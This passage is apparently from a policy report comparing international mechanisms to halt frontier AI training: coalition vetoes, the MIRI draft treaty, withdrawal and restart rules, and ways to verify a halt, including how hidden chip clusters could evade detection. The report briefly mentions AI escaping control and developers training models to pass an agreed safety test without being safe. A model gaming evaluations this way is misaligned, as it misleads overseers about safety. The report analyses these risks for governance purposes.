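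The same assumption makes the superpowers harder to deter. Suppose economic isolation would cost a superpower a tenth of its annual output for three years. If it thought it had an even chance of winning the race, it would carry on as long as it valued winning at more than 60% of a year's output. A permanent advantage over every rival would be worth much more than that. Amadori and colleagues accept that economic isolation may fail once superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, so they want the agreement in place early.

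Early action is also difficult. Chatham House's researchers expect governments to accept binding limits only after a disaster, and by then, according to Amadori and colleagues, trade pressure may no longer work. So the agreement would require governments to be badly frightened while the superpowers were still unsure of success. This is possible, particularly if a serious accident happened soon, but the coalition could not count on it.

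The final measure is the least convincing. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not accept that a training run is an armed attack. And few middle powers could use force against the United States or China without risking their own destruction.

The table compares the three approaches using the five conditions for a working veto.

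| Approach | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips or machines | Partly: strongest against US developers, weaker against China | Partly: suppliers know who buys, but not what they train | Yes: each government decides for itself | Partly: installed chips keep working | No: buyers can stockpile and build substitutes |
| Conditional market access | No: little hold over Chinese developers or open weights | Partly: tests and audits of models for sale | Not yet: the group has no common standard | Partly: it stops sales, not training | Partly: customers would want the models back |
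| Amadori agreement | Potentially: only if the superpowers eventually join | Not by itself: it relies on a separate framework | Mostly: penalties agreed in advance for each red line | Partly: severe on paper, doubtful against superpowers | Untested: members could take separate deals |

### What European leaders asked for in Dublin

Any of these plans would need the EU, so European governments' aims matter. Their leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI at an informal European Council meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Before the meeting, the Council's president, António Costa, said it would consider how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on AI governance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026).

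The leaders invited a guest for each half of the agenda. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, urged them to invest more and move faster. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of the dangers of AI, joined the discussion of its effects on society.

They wanted both oversight and their own models, but attached much larger sums to the models and the computing power behind them. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for technological sovereignty. It is already mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", or very large computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. A note prepared for the meeting listed Europe's dependence on outsiders for computing power, advanced models, semiconductors and cloud services, according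 to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

Costa said public trust required clear oversight, and wanted the EU to use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, G20 and UN. Estonia and Finland asked for a joint European response system for serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). These proposals would help Europe manage the risks of frontier AI, but would not give it a say in whether anyone trained a new model.

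This is a sensible position for countries that fear dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly advises middle powers to seek enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination, without trying to match the superpowers. But these aims are hard to combine with a veto. If Europe spends hundreds of billions of euros to catch up, it will have more to lose from a halt, and any coalition will have to cover another frontier project. European governments might still support limits that applied equally to everyone, since they would still be behind when negotiations began.

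Nobody expected a major decision in Dublin. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and Anthropic may have started its postponed run by then.

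## How would a treaty that can order a halt work?

No government outside the United States has the legal power to forbid the training run Anthropic has planned for January. A treaty could create that power, but its drafters would have to decide who can order a halt, who can lift it, and whether training continues while the members debate.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.). The agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build it safely.

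The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Any other country could join as an ordinary party. Each party would ban the forbidden work on its own territory and would help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think the agreement must eventually cover everyone, because if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

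The limits depend on training compute. Developers could use up to 10²² FLOP in a training run without permission, but would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would forbid larger runs, and would also forbid adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. GPT-4, from 2023, used about 20 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and Kimi K2.5 nearly six times as much, so Anthropic's January run would almost certainly be illegal. Under the draft, anyone who broke the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

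Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for capability. They set the ceiling slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models in August 2025, to leave a margin for better methods.

The draft would also give each party 120 days to move every large group of connected AI chips into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. A group counts as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

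Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running at full speed, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Repeating Kimi K2.5's training would take them more than 11 years. A violator would therefore need to connect many small groups of chips, which the draft also forbids.

### Why it restricts research too

Limits on compute become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could use 10²² FLOP to do what takes 10²⁴ today, and would need no permission. Progress can also come in jumps: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have saved about two years' worth of compute.

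The draft therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

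People could keep using existing AI. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ ceiling, and the weights of many were free to download. Developers could get exemptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, sometimes above the ceiling.

### What happens when Washington and Beijing disagree

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General. The Executive Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could dismiss them. Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would show the Technical Body its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

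The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the Technical Body. The effect of a disagreement would depend on the question:

| Decision | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start |
| Exempt a project from the ceiling | The project gets no exemption |
| Raise the ceiling | The ceiling stays where it is |
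| Lower the ceiling | An emergency cut expires after 30 days |
| Pause an approved run that looks dangerous | Either country can veto the pause |

Disagreement keeps development stopped in the first three cases, but in the last two it favours whichever government wants more development. That is a weakness, because a fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year if methods improve despite the research ban. Suppose the Director-General cut the ceiling to a third of its level after such an improvement, and the United States approved the cut but China did not. After 30 days the old ceiling would return, and developers could train models that the cut had prohibited. A safer rule would keep a pause or an emergency cut in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

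The draft's enforcement is strongest against small states. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, then impose sanctions. Finally, they could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. A member that found a forbidden run on its own territory would have to halt and report it. But the Council could hardly punish the United States or China, since each could block its decisions. If one of them cheated, the other would have to respond on its own.

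### Stop unless approved, or continue unless stopped

The MIRI draft mostly prohibits training by default. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A developer that passed its audits could continue unless an international network of AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable and ordered a pause. The treaty would give the institutes a legal power to order pauses that they lack today.

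The choice of default matters most when officials are slow. Suppose a training run takes three months and the institutes need four months to agree that it is too dangerous. If the developer needed approval first, the run would never start. If the run could continue until the institutes ordered a halt, the order would arrive a month after the model was finished.

Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Officials who fear blame for an accident have little reason to approve a training run, and if several governments hold vetoes, the most pessimistic one decides. A government could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. During a trade dispute, American inspectors might hold up every Chinese run, and Chinese inspectors could retaliate.

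The case for requiring approval is strongest for the few largest training runs, where a mistake could be irreversible and a delay of some months is tolerable. For small runs, requiring approval would mostly add paperwork. The MIRI draft exempts everything below 10²² FLOP, but that threshold is so low that many harmless projects would need approval from two governments.

### Leaving the halt to national regulators

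Other designs leave the power to halt with each government and use an international body to check how well governments use it. In Belfield's version, national regulators would license large training runs. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would help align their rules and monitor how they applied them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would press countries to regulate by barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips.

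Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal, published in Lawfare, members would regulate their own frontier developers, limit supplies to non-members, and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Sharing the benefits would give poorer countries a reason to join, which a prohibition alone would not.

In a 2023 paper on civilian AI governance, Robert Trager and others proposed certifying whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. An international organisation would assess whether a country's oversight met common standards. Members would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could withhold chips from those countries. Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, and the United States can stop airlines from starting new routes if their home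 regulator falls short.

These designs require governments to give up less. But suppose US regulators approved Anthropic's January run and inspectors from the international agency thought it too dangerous. The inspectors could recommend that the United States lose its certificate, but Anthropic could still start training the same day. Other members would have to stop buying American AI products or persuade Taiwan to withhold chips, and neither step would affect the chips already in Anthropic's data centres. Certification is better suited to bringing a careless government up to a common standard than to stopping a particular run.

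Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, would not restrict training. She fears that a ban would drive development underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol in the United States. She proposes an organisation of states and companies that would control the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which outside software uses advanced models. Developers who broke the rules could lose their access keys, and governments could veto the basic ethical standards.

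That veto applies to rules, and the organisation has power over a model only once the model connects to the outside world. The July attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came from an internal test. People can also run a downloaded open-weight model without requesting a key. Bayer concedes that a superintelligent system could have considerable influence through people even without a connection to the outside world.

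| Design | Who can order a halt | Who can lift it | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The ceiling applies automatically; the US or China can refuse smaller runs | The US and China together | Mostly, training stays stopped |
| Conditional treaty | The network of safety institutes | Presumably the same network | Training continues until they order a pause |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Each national regulator | The same regulator | Training continues, but new chips may stop arriving |
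| Jurisdictional certification | Each national government | The same government | Training continues, perhaps with trade limits |
| Bayer's API scheme | Nobody, for training | – | Training continues |

Only the first two would create an international power to stop a run. If governments adopted each design as written, it would do as follows on the five conditions for a working veto:

| Design | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
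|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Potentially: worldwide, if both superpowers join | Potentially: declared chips and resident inspectors | Mostly: clear, but either founder can block tighter limits | Partly: strong against small states, weak against founders | Partly: better methods would erode it |
| Conditional treaty | Only signatories | Mostly: compulsory audits | Partly: a pause needs an active decision | Partly: governments must carry out the order | Untested |
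| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Partly: weak over countries that make their own chips | Mostly: licences and monitoring | Partly: each regulator decides for itself | Partly: chip cut-offs work slowly | Partly: lasts while few countries can make the chips |
| Jurisdictional certification | Partly: depends on who trades with whom | Partly: it checks regulators more than projects | No: it judges countries, not runs | Partly: trade limits | Partly: members would want the trade back |
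| Bayer's API scheme | No: it omits training and internal use | Partly: a signalling and oversight system | No: it has no rule for halting training | No, for training | Untested |

### Leaving the agreement

A halt depends on members' willingness to stay in the treaty. For a workshop in July 2026, Finke studied how an agreement that capped training compute might end. He assumed that NATO's members and China would sign it and that the main penalty for breaking it would be damage to a country's reputation. Most of the earlier arms-control and environmental treaties in his survey let a country withdraw, and none lists the conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

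Drafters could leave out a right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country could then normally leave only if all parties agreed, if the parties had intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. But Finke expects that countries would be more likely to cheat if they had no lawful way out. He would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

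He bases the four-month notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a data centre, members who gave notice when building began could resume training in time to stay ahead. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction got faster, or if the limit were low enough for a small data centre to reach.

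The calculation is less reassuring when the country that leaves is already a leader. Suppose China gave four months' notice on 1 March and the United States did the same a week later. China would be free to train on 1 July and the United States on 8 July. China would gain only a week, so it would have little reason to leave just to get ahead. But its notice would probably end the halt for both, since neither would hold back while the other prepared to train. Both could spend the notice period collecting data, hiring researchers and planning their runs.

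Members of the MIRI agreement would also keep their chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that this shortens the time a defector would need to start a large training run. The United States or China could start one almost at once, while a small member that left would soon be short of chips. If members instead destroyed their chips and dismantled the chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose access to the AI they use now.

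### Starting again

A treaty also needs a way to end a halt once it has served its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), expert consensus that alignment methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Whatever the conditions, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the ceiling.

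Finke would raise the limit in steps and compares several triggers. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final year preparing for it. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately. However, governments might not accept its judgement, for example if the experts cared most about extinction and a government cared most about unemployment. Governments could give the council a narrower task, such as deciding whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, but the solutions might not be enough.

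Some people would also try to pass any test without making AI safe. For instance, if developers could resume development once a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in an agreed test, they would train models to do well on that test.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an earlier proposal for companies, has a simpler rule. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers pause related work. They resume when they meet set safety thresholds. The rule is easier to apply to a specific danger, such as help with bioweapons, than to the general worry that a more capable model might escape control.

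Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. This looks like the best compromise, because governments could sign before they knew exactly what safety required. It also postpones the hardest argument, which is whether those conditions are right. Members might still disagree when the period ended, so the treaty would need to specify whether the old limit stayed in force in the meantime.

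### Rule by two governments

Critics often object that a central power to halt AI development would entrench whoever founded it. Under the MIRI draft, Mistral would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with 10²³ FLOP in France, and the French government would have no vote. Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement can't work without the two leading powers, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. They would let the Council invite other countries to its discussions and perhaps admit some as members.

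The founders would have to obey the same ceiling as everyone else, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let its five nuclear powers keep their weapons. But the founders would control the exemptions. If both wanted to train a larger model for a purpose they called safe, they could agree to let each other do so, and no other country could stop them. Adding members with vetoes would make such deals harder, but it would also make it harder to lower the ceiling. Drafters could instead give other countries a veto only over exemptions, because blocking an exemption leaves the ceiling in place.

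Some critics worry more about how governments would use the powers the treaty gave them. Officials would know where all the large groups of chips were, inspect training runs and keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that governments could limit the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight.

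The reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to someone who doubts that anyone can build it, the agreement would impose certain surveillance to prevent an unlikely danger. Tracking researchers affects personal freedom most directly, so having independent courts oversee it would help. Researchers in China, which lacks such courts, would have less protection.

### What a long halt would cost

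A halt would delay any benefits of more capable AI, such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the delay, but whether it does depends on how long the halt lasts.

Suppose going ahead now carries a 10% risk of extinction, a halt would cut the risk to 2%, and each year of delay loses 1% of the value of a good outcome. Going ahead is worth 90% of the value of a good outcome. A halt of T years is worth 0.98 × (1 − 0.01T), which is more than 90% if the halt lasts eight years or less. If the risk of going ahead were 50%, a halt of up to 48 years would be worthwhile.

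This helps explain why people who take the danger seriously can disagree about a halt of several decades. MIRI's *Summary* calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so for MIRI a long halt is an easy choice. A person who puts the risk at 10% might accept a few years but not thirty, unless they put the loss from each year's delay at much less than 1%. The calculation also assumes that the halt works. If a secret project carried on, the world could lose the benefits and still face much of the risk.

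The halt might also become permanent. Scher and colleagues want to allow for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and they note that leaders could still end it early. But either founder could keep the ceiling in place indefinitely by refusing to raise it. China might do so if it feared that American companies would benefit more, and a government that had grown used to controlling AI might not want to give up that control. A fixed term would guard against this if members had to vote to extend the halt. But if extension required unanimity, one government that wanted to resume development could end the halt early by voting no. Requiring a large majority would be a reasonable compromise, but the United States and China have shown no sign that they would let others outvote them.

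### Before a crisis or after one

The most practical objection is that governments will not agree to any of this before a disaster. In their paper, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will did not exist. They suggest that governments adopt the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and accepting more burdensome limits as political support grows.

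In a Foreign Affairs essay published on 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He now proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the bodies that govern global finance. This is more modest than his 2023 certification scheme and would not stop a training run, but the standards could later help governments decide when to order a halt.

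Campaigners are more hopeful. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, points to a British bill introduced on 8 September that would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced similar legislation. These proposals show interest, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law in Britain, and the Trump administration opposes global limits.

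Scher and colleagues warn that if leaders wait for a disaster, chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and a model capable of causing a catastrophe may already exist by the time those leaders act. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train, which would be far more intrusive than controlling training alone.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, also wants to act early. In lectures introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security and management they need to slow it sharply later. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. He thinks the world may not be able to stop in a crisis if it has never practised slowing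 down.

It may already be too late for some kinds of control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that knowledge cannot be uninvented once it has spread, and that governments should focus on the most dangerous uses of AI. This is a strong argument against trying to recall models that people have already downloaded, but a weaker one against limiting new training, because a developer that knows how to train a frontier model still needs thousands of chips to do it.

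Governments can at least prepare a text, as Chatham House's researchers advise. They could start from the MIRI draft or from a more recent proposal by Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), which Just Security published in November. They would do well to first settle the default and the rule for resuming, while neither government knows whose training run will be the first to alarm the other.

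## Could a halt be verified?

If the United States and China agreed to halt frontier training before January, China would want evidence that Anthropic had not started its postponed run. Satellite photographs could show the company's data centres, but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or running existing models for customers.

Inspectors would have to establish where the world's AI chips are, what those chips are doing, and whether researchers are learning to do more with fewer of them. Scher and Thiergart survey the available methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They assume that the cheat is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want a forbidden training run to take it at least 100 times as long as it otherwise would. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, so he has reason to hope that verification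 works, but he and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods need years of development.

### Finding the chips

Governments could start with a registry that lists AI chips, their owners and their locations. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and cameras and gate checks would show whether anyone moved chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think the registry and the chip counts could be ready within a year. These measures would show how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it.

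New chips are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but placed only 15% of the total in particular buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

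Satellites can find some hidden sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

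Electricity records help in much the same range, but inspectors need the power company's cooperation, and the records expose information about its other customers. Factories and cryptocurrency miners can also draw 10 megawatts day and night. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a 100-chip site.

Deliberate concealment makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Their 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

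Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which shows the farthest it could be from each server. This gives only a rough position. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure version would take two to four years.

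### How much a hidden cluster could do

The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, and forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

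On those assumptions, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second (16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5) and would reach the ceiling in 63 million seconds, or two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would take five years. A hobbyist with one such cluster therefore poses little threat, but a government with a secret data centre could pose one.

The table applies the MIRI assumptions to larger clusters. The last column uses the much higher ceiling from *A Narrow Path*, another of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

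| Hidden H100s | Can satellites find the site if nobody disguises it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to verify, because satellites can usually find the sites large enough to exceed it within a few years. But if Epoch AI's estimate is right, that ceiling would have allowed OpenAI to train GPT-5. The MIRI ceiling would stop far more development, but a secret 1,000-chip site could exceed it in under two weeks.

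### Finding out what known chips do

Inspectors could easily confirm that switched-off chips are not training a model. But switching off every chip would also end the AI services people use now. If those services continue, inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden work, even though both consist of the same basic arithmetic.

Inspectors could read a developer's code. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for better tools. But reading the code would expose the developer's training methods and possibly its model weights, and China is already reluctant to let inspectors near its training processes.

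Limits on networks would reveal much less. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. Answering users' questions requires far less communication between groups of chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. They would check the cables and install cameras, but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year and consider it one of the most promising methods.

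Slow connections between pods would not be enough to enforce the MIRI ceiling, though. On the assumptions in the table, a single pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months without communicating with any other pod, so inspectors would need smaller pods or additional checks. Slow connections could also prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video. Better methods for training across distant sites would make the limits less effective.

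Inspectors could also check what a developer says its chips did. The developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would repeat a few short segments of the training run in a data centre that both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same results. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run. But the trusted data centre would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method needs one to five years of work.

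Even a perfect check of declared work would not show what the chips did the rest of the time. In a month, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a forbidden run at the MIRI ceiling would use only 4% of their capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of it. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations for a legitimate reason, to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP that actually takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. If a developer claimed to do that extra work but didn't, it would have spare capacity equal to five times the MIRI ceiling.

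Inspectors could also monitor power use, since training a model and using it to answer questions often produce different patterns. A government could probably disguise training by running it about 20% more slowly. Inspectors would do better if they first read the code for approved work and recorded its power pattern, then looked for changes. They would need to see the code again whenever the work changed substantially.

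In the long run, the chips could do more of the checking. One design seals a chip and a small secure processor in a box that destroys the chip if opened. The processor could record the chip's work or block unlicensed jobs. A version that fits existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design.

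Progress on secure chip controls has been slow. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance since a 2024 study, and still expected the controls to take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such controls feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

A more recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), describes a way to record fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would provide raw evidence of what the chips had done, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the work was allowed.

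The table summarises the main methods. The development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | What it can detect | Time to develop | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Under a year | A country's total computing power |
| Satellites | Large hidden sites | Under a year | Little beyond a site's location and size |
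| Network limits | Chips connected for large-scale training | Under a year | The layout of a data centre |
| Repeating declared work | False claims about what chips did | 1–5 years | Code, data and weights |
| Power patterns | Changes from approved work | Under 2 years | Code, during the first inspection |
| Secure processors beside or inside chips | Forbidden work on those chips | 2–5 years | Potentially little, if the design is secure |
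| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, projects and research | Under a year | Anything the person knows |

### Asking people

People may be the best source of information about a site that satellites cannot find. Inspectors could interview engineers on neutral ground if the engineers' governments let them travel. Whistleblowers could come forward without permission, but would need protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering them rewards, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

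These methods are ready now, and they can uncover almost any kind of violation. But a government that forbids interviews may have other secrets to protect, so its refusal is weak evidence of a violation. A small, loyal team is also less likely to include someone who would reveal one. Lie detectors would not solve this, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look, though.

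### Why a fixed ceiling erodes

Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that now takes 500 times the permitted compute would then come within the limit after log 500 / log g years. Under the MIRI ceiling, such a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A capability at 500 times the ceiling comes within reach | What takes 10,000 chips today takes 100 | What takes 16 chips today takes one |
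|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate as their historical estimate, and the other two rates are for faster progress. Real progress is less steady than the table suggests, and another invention like the transformer would bring the 5.7-year date forward by almost two years.

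Governments could respond by lowering the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, a training job that needs a large data centre today would fit in a container in a little over four years. The MIRI limit of 16 undeclared chips would have to fall to one in two and a half years to keep pace. Soon after, inspectors might have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

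This is why they would restrict research as well as training. In his 2026 paper, Scher guesses that banning frontier AI research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its present speed, the 5.7 years in the table would become 57. That is probably too hopeful, because the people who carried on might be unusually capable or have help from AI systems.

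### Checking research is harder

A researcher can test many ideas on very few chips. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. The MIRI draft lets people keep twice as many chips undeclared and use ten times as much compute without permission. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

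Research is easier to detect when it needs large experiments. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full value only at scale. A secret group would therefore have to test its ideas on more chips before it could rely on them. If it tried to use a declared data centre, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. An automated reviewer could do this and report only suspected violations, which would protect the developer's other secrets, but the review would work only if nobody found a way to fool it. A group with its own hidden data centre would avoid the review.

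Scher lists 28 possible measures, including auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and sting operations to find people willing to join a forbidden project. He warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects, and automated checks to work best at known companies.

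Automation could also make secret projects harder to find. Today, a covert laboratory needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems could do most of the research, the laboratory would need mainly chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do. The eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

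### Knowing is not the same as stopping

If the cameras went dark at a declared site with 100,000 H100s, its operator could pass the MIRI ceiling in three hours and match GPT-4's training compute in a little over two days. The scheme behind the Baruch Plan was meant to give about a year's warning.

The MIRI draft requires chips to be off whenever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole site as a reliable last resort, but the site is in the suspected country, whose government may refuse to cut the power. The MIRI draft also allows for remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips. Current chips are not secure enough for this, and the United States or China could presumably veto an order against its own chips.

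Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. Nuclear inspectors could not prevent open violations by North Korea either. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to a violation.

A government that discovered a violation might also struggle to convince others of it. If it learned of a secret site from a spy, it might not want to reveal its source, and the accused could deny everything. Inspectors with a right to visit could settle the matter, unless the accused refused to let them in or moved the chips first.

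Detection is useful even when nobody can force a violator to stop. A government is less likely to cheat if it expects to be caught and punished, and it can more safely agree to a halt if it will find out when a rival resumes. Members could make better use of a short warning by agreeing in advance what happens after each kind of finding. For example, the local power company could have standing orders to disconnect a large site if inspectors lose sight of it for more than an hour. The host government could cancel those orders, but the other members would then know within the hour that it had broken the agreement.

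## Would a shared AI project give its members a veto?

Several governments could build frontier AI together instead of restricting every developer by treaty. Each would have a vote only on what their joint project did. If Germany and Japan owned shares in such a project, they could vote against its next training run, but they couldn't stop Anthropic or Alibaba from starting their own.

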